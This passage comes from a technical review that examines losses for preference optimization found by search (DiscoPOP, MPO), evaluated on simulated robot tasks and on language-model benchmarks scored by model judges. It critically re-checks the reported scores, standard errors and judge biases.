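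The researchers ran a separate search for each of four problems (the travelling salesman, vehicle routing and two kinds of scheduling). They then fixed the discovered losses and used them to train new policies with the full budget at three problem sizes, two of which were not used in the search. The discovered losses led to better solutions than the hand-designed preference losses in all 12 cases. For the travelling salesman with 100 cities, the routes were 0.088% longer than the optimum, against 0.174% for the better of the two hand-designed losses. With 1,000 cities the figures were 9.4% and 10.6%, and for vehicle routing with 1,000 customers they were 3.4% and 7.0%. Some margins in scheduling were much smaller, such as 3,102 against 3,104 on the largest job-shop problems (lower is better), and the results tables include no measure of variation across repeated training runs.

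On the two problems where Gu and colleagues tested the parts separately, the pair loss contributed more of the gain than the weights did. For the travelling salesman problem, the pair loss still uses DPO's logistic curve, but without a reference policy and with a margin that shrinks as the cost difference grows. The weight has the opposite effect, giving pairs with a large cost difference more influence. Although the search could have produced any program, it kept the logistic curve and changed the curve's input and the emphasis on different pairs.

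*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the search procedure itself, though on problems other than training losses. It compares 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and equation discovery. Models that were equally good at solving a task in one attempt often had very different results after 30 generations. The best predictor of the final result was how often a model improved on the best solution so far, and successful models did this by making small changes to good solutions. Producing more novel candidates didn't help by itself.

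The printed DiscoPOP run looks more like those of the weaker models in that study. It improved once in 14 trainings and jumped from margins to focal losses to label smoothing. This is only one run, but the comparison suggests that a model better at refinement might make more progress in 100 trainings.

The DiscoPOP search also left fixed how to choose which earlier candidates to show the language model and what kind of change to request. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. If the best score rises by less than a threshold over a window of recent attempts, a language model writes a new search strategy, and the search continues with all earlier candidates still available. With 100 attempts per task, about as many as in the DiscoPOP search, EvoX beat similar systems on most of nearly 200 problems in mathematics, computer systems and programming.

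Those problems have evaluators that give precise scores using a small fraction of the compute needed to train a language model. Moving the method to preference losses would be harder, because the system would have to measure progress with a selection score in which one mark on one answer can determine which of two losses ranks higher.

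## Testing losses on simulated robots

A policy for a simulated robot can be scored by its true reward instead of by a judge that may simply prefer longer answers. This is part of why Alfano and colleagues built robot tasks for their work, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. They argue that comparisons on language models are expensive, noisy, and affected by model size and training settings.

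Robot policies also take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat every training run. The main comparison covers 19 training objectives on five versions of a dataset, with 25 agents for each combination, for a total of 2,375 agents. The repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance, which the single runs in the DiscoPOP search could not show.

In a simulator, researchers can also set the number of wrong labels exactly. They can compute the correct label for every pair, flip 30% of the labels at random and train again with everything else unchanged. With human raters, nobody knows for certain which choices were mistakes.

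### The Three-Legged Ant task

The Ant is a standard simulated robot with four legs, and the usual task is to make it move forward. The Three-Legged Ant task adds a large penalty for using the fourth leg. It comes from Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*, the MPO paper's original title.

The data come from two agents. The original agent learned the ordinary Ant task and scores 6,000 on it, but only 1,700 on the new task because it uses all four legs. The target agent learned the new task directly and scores 3,900. Preference training starts from the original agent and must bring it close to the target agent using only recorded trajectories. Alfano and colleagues chose this setup to resemble language-model training, where a model that already writes fluently must also meet a style requirement.

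The dataset contains 1,280 pairs of trajectories. Each trajectory has 1,000 steps, and both trajectories in a pair start from the same state. A simulated judge compares their true rewards and picks a winner according to the Bradley-Terry model. The dataset comes in three kinds:

- **Clean:** each pair has one trajectory from each agent.
- **Mixed quality:** a random draw decides which agent produces each trajectory. About half the pairs then compare the two agents, a quarter compare the target agent with itself, and a quarter compare the original agent with itself.
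- **Flipped:** the pairs are the clean ones, but each label has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being reversed. At 30%, about 384 of the 1,280 labels are wrong.

Alfano and colleagues also tried a judge that makes more mistakes on pairs with similar rewards. They raised the judge's temperature, which divides the reward difference before it enters the sigmoid. A temperature of about 2,600 would reverse 30% of labels for trajectories 2,200 points apart and 49% for those 100 points apart. They found no significant difference from random flips and did not report the scores. However, this is a weak test if the pairs compare the two agents, because most pairs then have about the same reward gap and the judge is about equally likely to mislabel any of them.

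Both kinds of bad data put some of the original agent's trajectories among the chosen ones. If the judge always prefers the target agent's trajectory to the original agent's, the target agent supplies 100% of the chosen trajectories in the clean data, 75% in the mixed-quality data and 70% when 30% of labels are flipped. SFT only imitates the chosen trajectories, and its score closely follows this share: 3,287 at 100%, 2,733 at 90%, 2,345 at 80%, 2,344 at 75% and 2,049 at 70%.

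### Results on the ant

The table gives the average score of 25 agents with its standard error. The number in brackets is the average rescaled so that the original agent's 1,700 becomes 0 and the target agent's 3,900 becomes 1. A negative number means training made the agent worse at the task. The three discovered losses come from the one-step MPO family, and $g$ is the function applied to the difference between the chosen and rejected trajectories.

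| Loss | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3,287 ± 62 (0.72) | 2,344 ± 40 (0.29) | 2,733 ± 45 (0.47) | 2,345 ± 37 (0.29) | 2,049 ± 33 (0.16) |
| DPO | 3,528 ± 58 (0.83) | 2,766 ± 89 (0.48) | 3,082 ± 80 (0.63) | 2,530 ± 97 (0.38) | 1,519 ± 140 (−0.08) |
| IPO | 3,618 ± 44 (0.87) | 2,937 ± 85 (0.56) | 3,162 ± 66 (0.66) | 2,392 ± 136 (0.31) | 1,133 ± 115 (−0.26) |
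| CPO | 3,450 ± 55 (0.80) | 2,322 ± 208 (0.28) | 2,967 ± 58 (0.58) | 2,427 ± 44 (0.33) | 2,000 ± 35 (0.14) |
| SimPO | 3,683 ± 78 (0.90) | 3,117 ± 185 (0.64) | 2,314 ± 752 (0.28) | 118 ± 715 (−0.72) | −3,828 ± 341 (−2.51) |
| LPO (linear) | 3,774 ± 102 (0.94) | 2,841 ± 46 (0.52) | 3,617 ± 69 (0.87) | 2,705 ± 370 (0.46) | 1,569 ± 156 (−0.06) |
| MPO, fixed $g$, found on 10% flips | 3,789 ± 60 (0.95) | 3,210 ± 60 (0.69) | 3,813 ± 47 (0.96) | 3,280 ± 83 (0.72) | 3,279 ± 83 (0.72) |
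| MPO, learned $g$, found on mixed quality | 3,560 ± 333 (0.85) | 3,627 ± 79 (0.88) | 3,371 ± 410 (0.76) | 3,230 ± 259 (0.70) | 2,681 ± 251 (0.45) |
| MPO, learned $g$, found on 30% flips | 3,931 ± 69 (1.01) | 3,244 ± 55 (0.70) | 3,834 ± 82 (0.97) | 3,735 ± 84 (0.93) | 3,417 ± 82 (0.78) |

The standard error of the gap between two averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap of less than about twice that value could easily be chance.

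On clean data, the margins are small. The best discovered loss matches the target agent's score of 3,931, but LPO is only 1.3 combined standard errors behind and SimPO 2.4. SFT alone closes 72% of the gap between the original agent and the target agent, which leaves little room for a better preference loss to improve the score.

The gap between discovered and hand-designed losses is much larger when 30% of the labels are flipped. The best discovered loss reaches 3,417 ± 82, while the best hand-designed loss, SFT, reaches 2,049 ± 33, a difference of about 15 combined standard errors. Their rescaled scores are 0.78 and 0.16. CPO scores about the same as SFT. The other hand-designed preference losses score lower, even though, unlike SFT, they use the rejected trajectories. DPO, IPO and SimPO leave the agent worse than it was before training.

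In some cases, scores varied widely between agents. With 25 agents, the standard deviation is five times the standard error, so it is about 1,850 points for LPO at 20% flips. Agents can hardly score much above 3,900, so a standard deviation that large around an average of 2,705 means that some of them failed badly. Some agents also failed badly with SimPO at 10% flips, where the standard deviation is 3,760.

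Alfano and colleagues attribute much of the pattern among hand-designed losses to SFT. They think losses with an SFT term handle wrong labels better, while losses without one do better on mixed-quality data. The scores at 30% flips fit this account, since SFT, CPO and ORPO come first among the hand-designed entries. But their search of the one-step family with $g$ fixed gave the SFT term a low weight on flipped data and a higher weight on mixed-quality data. They take this as confirmation, although it contradicts their account. They also attribute SimPO's collapse to the lack of any SFT, but this is also uncertain because the latest version of the paper lists SimPO among the losses that followed ten epochs of SFT.

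### Checking the table

The two-step search with fixed $g$ found DPO again on both the mixed-quality and the 10% flipped data, so the scores of these two losses are in effect new measurements of DPO. Across the five datasets, they differ from DPO's original scores by at most 168 points and at most 1.2 combined standard errors, which suggests that the standard errors are realistic. The noise on this task is therefore far smaller than the large gains on flipped data.

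The gap between R-DPO and DPO is more troubling. R-DPO differs from DPO only by a correction for the lengths of the two outputs. If every trajectory has 1,000 steps, the correction is zero and the two losses are the same formula. Yet on clean data R-DPO scores 2,606 ± 65 and DPO scores 3,528 ± 58. The difference of 922 points is more than twice the gap between DPO and the best discovered loss on the same data. Some trajectories may have ended early, for example because the robot fell over, or the two methods may have had different values of β. If the cause was β or some other setting, differences in setup can affect scores more than differences between losses.

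KTO's results also look wrong. It scores 1,534 on clean data, below the original agent, and its score barely changes as the flips increase. The setup probably failed, so these results are poor evidence against KTO.

By contrast, ORPO and CPO score within two combined standard errors of each other on all five datasets. This is expected, because their preference terms are nearly the same on long outputs.

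The most consequential oddity in the table is that the discovered loss with fixed $g$ scores almost the same with 20% of labels flipped (3,280 ± 83) as with 30% flipped (3,279 ± 83). In the other 20 rows where Alfano and colleagues report both noise levels, the score is always lower at 30%, typically by about 800 points. The smallest drop is 73 points, for R-DPO, whose agents had hardly improved on the original agent. Even if the discovered loss performed equally well at both noise levels, two separate averages with these standard errors would be within a point of each other only about 1% of the time. A copying error, or the same set of runs entered twice, is more likely. The table doesn't show which of the two entries is wrong.

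The error matters most at 30% flips. The loss in this row is a variant of CPO with different constants. If its figure of 3,279 is correct, it trails the best discovered loss by only 1.2 combined standard errors, and a CPO formula with well-chosen constants achieves nearly all of the gain. If the true figure is much lower, the learned $g$ accounts for more of the gain. Learning $g$ clearly improves the results on mixed-quality data (3,627 against 3,210), and also at 20% flips if the figure of 3,280 is correct. On clean data and at 10% flips, the two kinds of discovered loss are statistically tied, although Alfano and colleagues say that learning $g$ improves the results on every dataset.

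### Updating pairs that are already ranked correctly

To see how the growing slopes of the losses with a learned $g$ affect training, Alfano and colleagues plotted the strength of the update against the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected trajectories, and marked where the training pairs lay. The updates from SimPO and ORPO faded once the chosen trajectory was clearly more likely than the rejected one, while those from the discovered losses continued and lowered the probability of the rejected trajectories further. On this task, lowering that probability helps the robot unlearn its old way of walking.

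They first cite RRHF and SLiC-HF as support. RRHF's preference term becomes zero once the chosen trajectory is more likely than the rejected one, while SLiC-HF's stays positive until the chosen trajectory is more likely by a margin δ. SLiC-HF scores higher on all five datasets. But RRHF also divides log probabilities by length, which changes the balance between its preference term and its SFT term, so the margin may not explain all of the difference in scores.

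LPO, short for Linear Preference Optimization, is a better test. Training maximises

$$\lambda\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$$

Here λ weights the chosen trajectory, and the loss keeps pushing the two trajectories' probabilities apart just as strongly, however well the policy ranks the pair. SLiC-HF becomes LPO if δ is larger than any margin the policy reaches, because the hinge then never switches off and the SFT term only adds to the weight on the chosen trajectory. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of stopping the push once the margin reaches δ, as long as the other settings are equally good. LPO scores higher on all five datasets, by 519 points on clean data and 1,288 at 10% flips. At 20% and 30% flips, its lead is less than two combined standard errors.

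LPO's results support the idea on clean and lightly flipped data, but they don't explain the best result at 30% flips, where LPO scores 1,569. Comparing the losses' slopes suggests what is missing. In the next table, Δ is the policy's log probability of the chosen trajectory minus that of the rejected one, and the slope measures how strongly the preference term pushes Δ up. The slopes for CPO and SLiC-HF use example constants, but the scores, rescaled as before, come from the tuned versions. The slopes for the two MPO losses come from their simplified formulas, except that the squared term in the loss found on 30% flips again counts as zero when Δ is negative. Without that exception, the slope at Δ = −2 would be −5.6, which contradicts Alfano and colleagues' description of the loss as applying only its SFT term to incorrectly ranked pairs.

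| Loss | Slope at Δ = −2 | Slope at Δ = 0 | Slope at Δ = 2 | Clean score | Score at 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| SLiC-HF (δ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| LPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| MPO, found on mixed quality | 4.7 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| MPO, found on 30% flips | 0 | 0.12 | 5.6 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

The last three losses all keep pushing on correctly ranked pairs. Only the one found on data with 30% of labels flipped stops pushing on incorrectly ranked pairs, and it does far better than the others when many labels are wrong.

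Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and the policy favours the target agent's trajectories by 2. A correctly labelled pair then has Δ = 2, and a flipped pair has Δ = −2. Under CPO's preference term, the correct pairs push towards the target agent with a combined strength of 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.08, while the flipped pairs push back with 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.26. The policy's preference for the target agent therefore falls until the two balance at Δ = 0.85, where the odds between the two trajectories match the 70:30 split in the labels. A smaller β lets them balance at a larger Δ, but the flipped pairs still limit how large it gets. Under the loss found on 30% flips, the correct pairs push with 0.7 × 5.6 = 3.9, and the flipped pairs push back only through the SFT term.

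By the same arithmetic, LPO's correct pairs should outweigh the flipped ones by 0.7 to 0.3, so something else must explain its failure, possibly unstable training. Each training batch has two pairs, so with 30% of labels flipped, about 9% of batches contain only wrong labels, and LPO still makes full-strength updates on them.

A loss that ignores incorrectly ranked pairs suits the ant data because they contain only two ways of walking, and even with 30% of the labels flipped, most still point to the better one. With more varied data, the policy could just as easily be wrong about a whole group of pairs, and this kind of loss would not correct those mistakes.

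### How far the ant results reach

The search chose each discovered loss by its score on the Three-Legged Ant, and the main table gives scores on the same task. In the column for the data used to find a loss, that loss's score measures again the quantity that the search maximised. The other columns partly test the loss on data that its search did not use, but the robot, the goal and the two agents are the same.

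The losses with a learned $g$ do well in this partial test. Alfano and colleagues list five of them, with 20 scores in total on kinds of data not used in the search. In 17 of the 20, the discovered loss beats the best existing loss, though sometimes by only a few points. The discovered losses also kept the same settings across datasets, while the hand-designed ones had theirs chosen separately for each. In one of the three exceptions, the gap is large enough to matter. The one-step loss found on data with 10% flips scores 3,724 on that data but only 1,771 at 30% flips, which is lower than SFT. The loss found at 30% flips also does well with fewer flips, so searching on the hardest data seems safer than searching on mild data, but this conclusion is tentative because there is only one loss of each kind.

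Alfano and colleagues also used a second robot task, the one-legged Hopper, which would have been a much better test. Training starts from a random policy instead of an agent that can already move, so the policy has to learn the whole behaviour from 5,120 pairs. The trajectories come from an expert agent that scores 2,100 and a weak agent that scores 900, and they form the same three kinds of dataset.

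| Loss | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,796 ± 78 | 458 ± 82 | 693 ± 131 |
| IPO | 2,049 ± 13 | 1,606 ± 91 | 739 ± 118 |
| CPO | 2,078 ± 12 | 1,078 ± 35 | 1,813 ± 33 |
| ORPO | 2,022 ± 15 | 1,039 ± 20 | 1,710 ± 33 |
| SimPO | 2,027 ± 15 | 1,460 ± 94 | 1,794 ± 65 |

The later version of the paper gives Hopper scores only for hand-designed losses, so it contains no evidence that a loss found on the ant works on another robot. The first version described a search for losses on Hopper, and the later version still lists settings for one, with 128 generations of 256 agents, or 32,768 training runs.

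The Hopper results only partly confirm the conclusions from the ant, although Alfano and colleagues say that they confirm them. SimPO and IPO lead on mixed-quality data in both tasks. With 10% of labels flipped, however, IPO and DPO are the best of these five losses on the ant and the worst on Hopper, while SimPO goes from last on the ant to nearly tied for first on Hopper. Alfano and colleagues also write that SimPO is the only loss to do significantly better than the weak agent on mixed-quality data, but IPO scores higher than SimPO, and even ORPO is seven standard errors above 900. SimPO needed an unusually large margin, γ = 10, to do well.

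If the ranking of five familiar losses can change this much between two simulated robots, a discovered loss could easily lose its advantage too.

### Other preference benchmarks for robots

Several existing benchmarks could provide a broader test. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) created one, *B-Pref*, for reinforcement learning from preferences. It uses simulated teachers so that researchers can evaluate new methods quickly, without waiting for human answers. These teachers behave irrationally in many ways, and B-Pref measures both how well a method performs and how well it copes with the teachers' irrationality.

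This goes further than the ant experiments, where labels are wrong either at random or because the two trajectories are close in reward. A human might, for instance, remember the end of a clip better than its beginning and make the same mistake again and again. A loss that relies on the policy's own ranking could have trouble with such consistent errors, because the policy may learn them. But Lee and colleagues also used B-Pref to compare ways of choosing informative questions for the teacher, a step that training on a fixed set of pairs doesn't include.

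Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Researchers usually measure performance by the share of attempts that succeed. They can generate preferences from the tasks' reward functions, as with the ant, although Meta-World was not designed for learning from preferences. Because the tasks vary, researchers could search for a loss on some and test it on others with the same arm.

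D4RL is a collection of recorded trajectories for training policies without new data. Researchers add preference labels to short segments, using the recorded rewards or human raters, and report scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The human labels would be especially useful because their errors do not come from a formula the experimenters chose.

None of the searches described earlier tested its losses on these benchmarks, though another group may have tried one of the discovered losses there.

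D4RL comes closest to the fixed datasets for which the discovered losses were made, but its labelled segments usually start from different states. The MPO derivation assumes that both trajectories in a pair start from the same state, so that the constant $c(x)$ cancels. When the starting states differ, the constants differ too, and the loss partly compares those states instead of what the robot did from them.

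## Testing losses on language models

Because no simulator can compute the true quality of a chat answer, researchers comparing losses on language models usually use another language model to judge the answers, and the judge's errors affect the results. Lu and colleagues also report only one trained model per loss for their main tests, so chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out than in the ant experiments.

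### From answers to scores

Three of the tests of DiscoPOP rely on model judges. A fourth, on film reviews, uses a sentiment classifier instead.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | A little over 800 single instructions | 694 forum posts to summarise |
| Comparison | None, each answer gets its own mark | Answer from GPT-4 or from the SFT model | Summary chosen by people or written by the SFT model |
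| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Score | Average mark from 0 to 10 | Share of comparisons won | Share of comparisons won |
| Standard error | Not reported | Reported | Reported, but unusable with length control |

The MT-Bench judge scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't influence it, but it has to apply the same scale to every answer. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of 160 independent scores would have a standard error of 0.16, which is more than the gap between DPO and any of the seven shortlisted losses.

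In AlpacaEval, a judge compares two answers to the same instruction, one from the trained model and one from a fixed reference model. Lu and colleagues ran it once with GPT-4 as the reference and once with the SFT model from which training started. A model that wins 13% of comparisons against GPT-4 is much weaker than GPT-4 but may still be good for its size. A win rate of 50% against the SFT model would mean that preference training had made no difference the judge could detect.

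Judges tend to favour longer answers, and preference training often makes answers longer. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression to the verdicts. In simplified form, the probability of winning on instruction $x$ is

$$P(\text{win}\mid x)=\sigma\big(\theta+\varphi\,\ell_x+\psi\,d_x\big)$$

Here $\ell_x$ depends on the difference in length between the two answers, $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and θ is the trained model's general strength relative to the reference model. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this probability with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

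Correcting for length lowers DPO's win rate against the SFT model from 78.72% to 63.34%. Against GPT-4, it raises DPO's win rate from 11.23% to 12.81%, presumably because GPT-4's answers are longer. However, a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and the regression can't separate that benefit from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Lu and colleagues trained new models for TL;DR, a summarization task named after the "too long; didn't read" summaries that Reddit users add to their posts. They started from the same SFT model and trained on about 8,000 preference pairs, a tenth of the dataset. They scored the summaries using the AlpacaEval software with a judging prompt written for summaries, and left the difficulty term out of the length correction.

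### What the standard errors cover

The standard error of a win rate estimates how much the win rate would vary with a different sample of instructions. It also includes random variation in individual answers and verdicts, since this adds to the spread of the results. But if the judge consistently favors a certain style, the win rate shifts and the standard error doesn't reflect the shift.

The more important omission here is variation between training runs. Training again with the data in a different order gives a slightly different model, whose answers may all be a little better or worse. Testing one model on a million instructions would reduce its standard error almost to zero but would not measure this variation. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of a typical gap between two losses on AlpacaEval would rise from about 1.4 points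 to 2.0.

The errors for length-controlled win rates look too small even for the uncertainty they are meant to cover. On TL;DR, Lu and colleagues report all of them as 0.00 and explain that they rounded down values below 0.001. A win rate measured from 694 comparisons cannot be that precise. The software probably computes how much the fitted probability varies between instructions. With the length term at zero and no difficulty term, that probability is the same for every post, so its variation is zero.

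If this explanation is right, the length-controlled errors on AlpacaEval are also too small. That would explain why DPO's error against the SFT model is 0.30 with length control and 1.26 without it, even though both are calculated from the same verdicts.

### DiscoPOP on AlpacaEval

The table gives win rates in percent, with the standard errors Lu and colleagues report. "LC" stands for length-controlled. The released DPO model is Hugging Face's Zephyr 7B Gemma, whose training recipe Lu and colleagues reused.

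| Loss | GPT-4, raw | SFT model, raw | GPT-4, LC | SFT model, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 63.34 ± 0.30 |
| DPO, released model | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 75.75 ± 1.31 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 59.88 ± 0.41 |
| SLiC | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 75.05 ± 1.34 | 13.16 ± 0.69 | 59.67 ± 0.42 |
| KTO, pairwise | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 78.81 ± 1.25 | 13.58 ± 0.67 | 62.76 ± 0.31 |
| DiscoPOP | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 79.27 ± 1.24 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |
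| PADLL | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 81.10 ± 1.21 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 64.14 ± 0.28 |
| AQFL | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 79.32 ± 1.23 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 64.41 ± 0.34 |
| AQL | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 76.34 ± 1.30 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 60.94 ± 0.36 |
| DBAQL | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 72.06 ± 1.42 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 54.40 ± 0.38 |
| CELL | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 71.75 ± 1.39 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 57.48 ± 0.34 |
| PFL | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 68.27 ± 1.44 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 56.14 ± 0.43 |

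The paper's main claim for DiscoPOP on this benchmark is the rise in the raw win rate against GPT-4, from 11.23% to 13.21%. The difference is 1.98 points, or about 16 instructions. If the two results are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{1.02^2+0.97^2}=1.41$$

The gap is therefore 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time.

This calculation somewhat understates the evidence for DiscoPOP, because both models answered the same instructions. An instruction that is easy for one is probably easy for the other, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be 1.00 and the gap would be 2.0 standard errors. Lu and colleagues report only each model's own standard error, so the actual figure is unknown.

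When scored against GPT-4 with length control, DiscoPOP leads the DPO model its researchers trained by 1.97 points, but leads the publicly released DPO model by only 0.05.

The comparison with the SFT model is more favourable to DiscoPOP, which has the highest length-controlled win rate, 65.18%. Its lead over the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained is 1.84 points, or 4.2 combined standard errors. But the two DPO models differ by 3.46 points, or 6.8 combined standard errors, although they share a loss, a starting model and a dataset. Either the standard errors are too small, as the TL;DR figures suggest, or the details of a training run can matter more than the choice between these two losses. The 1.84-point lead is therefore not firm evidence that DiscoPOP is a better loss.

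Two other discovered losses, PADLL and AQFL, did about as well as DiscoPOP. PADLL had the highest raw win rates, and AQFL had the highest length-controlled win rate against GPT-4. Lu and colleagues say that the differences among the three are significant only on the measure where DiscoPOP leads.

PADLL's success makes DiscoPOP's unusual shape look less important. PADLL is DPO's loss multiplied by 0.9, with the weight halved on pairs where ρ is below zero. It has no dip and never pushes the policy towards a rejected output.

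A comparison with CELL, however, provides some evidence that DiscoPOP may benefit from using ρ to change the proportions of its logistic and exponential losses. CELL always combines the same two losses in equal parts, and its raw win rate against GPT-4 is 2.94 points lower than DiscoPOP's, a gap of 2.1 combined standard errors. But this is only one of many possible comparisons, and it uses a single model for each loss.

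### DiscoPOP on Reddit summaries

DiscoPOP's advantage disappears on TL;DR. The next table again gives win rates in percent, without the unusable errors for length control.

| Loss | Human-chosen summary, raw | Human-chosen summary, LC | SFT model, raw | SFT model, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.27 ± 1.07 | 82.82 | 54.38 ± 1.52 | 54.64 |
| SLiC | 83.02 ± 1.29 | 63.41 | 53.03 ± 1.52 | 54.11 |
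| KTO, pairwise | 85.34 ± 1.18 | 80.26 | 51.15 ± 1.54 | 50.0 |
| DiscoPOP | 87.63 ± 1.10 | 81.88 | 53.46 ± 1.52 | 55.10 |
| PADLL | 88.54 ± 1.05 | 76.13 | 55.34 ± 1.52 | 55.64 |
| AQFL | 85.03 ± 1.22 | 76.23 | 49.56 ± 1.53 | 50.38 |

DPO does slightly better than DiscoPOP on three of the four measures and slightly worse on the fourth. Both raw gaps are about 0.4 combined standard errors, so this test shows no clear difference between the two losses. AQFL, one of the best losses on AlpacaEval, does no better than the SFT model.

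The test may show little about which loss is better. The preference-trained model wins 88% of the time against human-chosen summaries but only 54% against the SFT model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these two numbers imply that the SFT model would itself beat the human-chosen summaries about 86% of the time. Preference training therefore added only about two percentage points to the win rate against human-chosen summaries, which leaves little room for one loss to do better than another.

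The length-controlled columns deserve little weight. KTO and AQL both get exactly 50.0% against the SFT model, although their raw win rates are 51.15% and 46.00%. This suggests that the regression failed for them. Against the human-chosen summaries, length control lowers DPO's win rate by 5 points and SLiC's by 20. Lu and colleagues say that omitting the difficulty term has only a small effect, but they don't show the results with the term included.

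### How far the tests were held out

Sakana AI presented AlpacaEval and the other additional tasks as a check that the losses had not merely overfitted to MT-Bench, and said that the results generally held up. The check is sound for the seven shortlisted losses, because they were chosen on MT-Bench scores alone.

These tasks were not held out for DiscoPOP, however, because Lu and colleagues picked it from the shortlist partly for its results on them. Its scores on these tasks are probably somewhat too high, since lucky results would have helped it to be chosen.

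Averaging over the whole shortlist avoids this problem, and it shows no advantage for the discovered losses over the hand-designed ones. On AlpacaEval against GPT-4, the models trained with the seven discovered losses have an average raw win rate of 11.6%, the same as the four trained with hand-designed losses. With length control, the averages are 13.3% for the discovered losses and 13.6% for the hand-designed ones. On TL;DR, the models trained with discovered losses win 50.2% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 52.9% for the three trained with hand-designed losses. DBAQL, which had the best MT-Bench score, is worse than DPO on all four AlpacaEval measures.

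Two or three losses on the list could still be better than DPO despite these averages, and a search needs to find only one. But confirming that a loss is better requires a new test after it has been chosen, and Lu and colleagues report no such test.

AlpacaEval is also close to the task used in the search. The models were trained on the same data with the same recipe as in the search, and in both cases a version of GPT-4 judged answers to general questions. Alfano and colleagues draw a similar contrast with their own work, writing that DiscoPOP's search optimised the loss directly on the final task. TL;DR comes closer to testing whether the loss is useful elsewhere, because it has new training data and a different kind of output, and DiscoPOP did not beat DPO on it.

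### How well model judges agree with people

The case for model judges rests largely on their agreement with people. *Testing the Testers* (2025) summarises the original evidence from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the evaluators agreed with one another (81%).

Newer judges have hardly improved on this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that human experts had also judged. The models agreed with the experts in 79% to 85% of the cases where the experts had a preference. Norman and colleagues argue that these figures are misleading because some agreement arises by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.38 to 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

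However, chance alone can't explain such a large drop. If two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, but the kappa in their example is 0.48. The kappa calculation probably includes ties, which the agreement figure leaves out. If "first answer", "second answer" and "tie" are about equally common, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement. So the judges do fairly well when people see a clear difference, but less well at recognising when people see none. This is a serious weakness for comparing losses, because two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model will often give answers of nearly equal quality.

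Agreement with people is also a limited measure of a judge's accuracy. Norman and colleagues tested the same judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched human preferences on MT-Bench almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 (83% against 85%), but it picked the correct answer on JudgeBench 67% of the time, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. The study did not include the GPT-4 versions that judged DiscoPOP. If they resembled GPT-4o, they could have rewarded many answers that read well but were wrong.

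The study concerns judges that compare two answers. It doesn't test marks from 0 to 10, which the DiscoPOP search relied on.

### Biases of model judges

Norman and colleagues found large differences in position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost neutral, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Some biased judges were also very consistent, so getting the same verdict again doesn't show that it is sound. Evaluators can remove position bias by showing each pair in both orders, or turn it into random noise by shuffling the order.

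The evidence on length bias is mixed. In the same study, the correlation between length difference and verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge, and Norman and colleagues conclude that the preference for longer answers has become small. Correlations this low are surprising, because even an unbiased judge should often prefer the longer answer when it is more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias varies by model family, so a correction designed for one company's judge may not suit another's.

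Style may be the greater problem. The same paper reports baseline style biases from 0.10 to 0.76 across judges, and warns that they could disadvantage models trained on text with less Markdown formatting. AlpacaEval's correction adjusts for length but not for headings, bullet points or bold type. A loss that trains a model to use formatting the judge rates higher would therefore raise the length-controlled win rate too.

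A judge may also rate its own text more highly. This bias might raise GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval, but that should lower every loss's win rate by a similar amount and have little effect on how the losses rank.

### Scores that rise without better answers

Lu and colleagues chose AlpacaEval partly because its length-controlled win rates had a reported correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) repeated the comparison with 23 models and an Arena ranking adjusted for style. The length-controlled win rate had a rank correlation of only 0.75 with that ranking, slightly below the raw win rate at 0.76. Arena-Hard, a newer benchmark with harder prompts, reached 0.91.

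Even a correlation of 0.98 would have been weak support for claims about small differences between losses. The models in such rankings differ widely in size, training data and developer, so a benchmark can put them in roughly the right order and still be too imprecise to show whether one version of a model is two points better than another.

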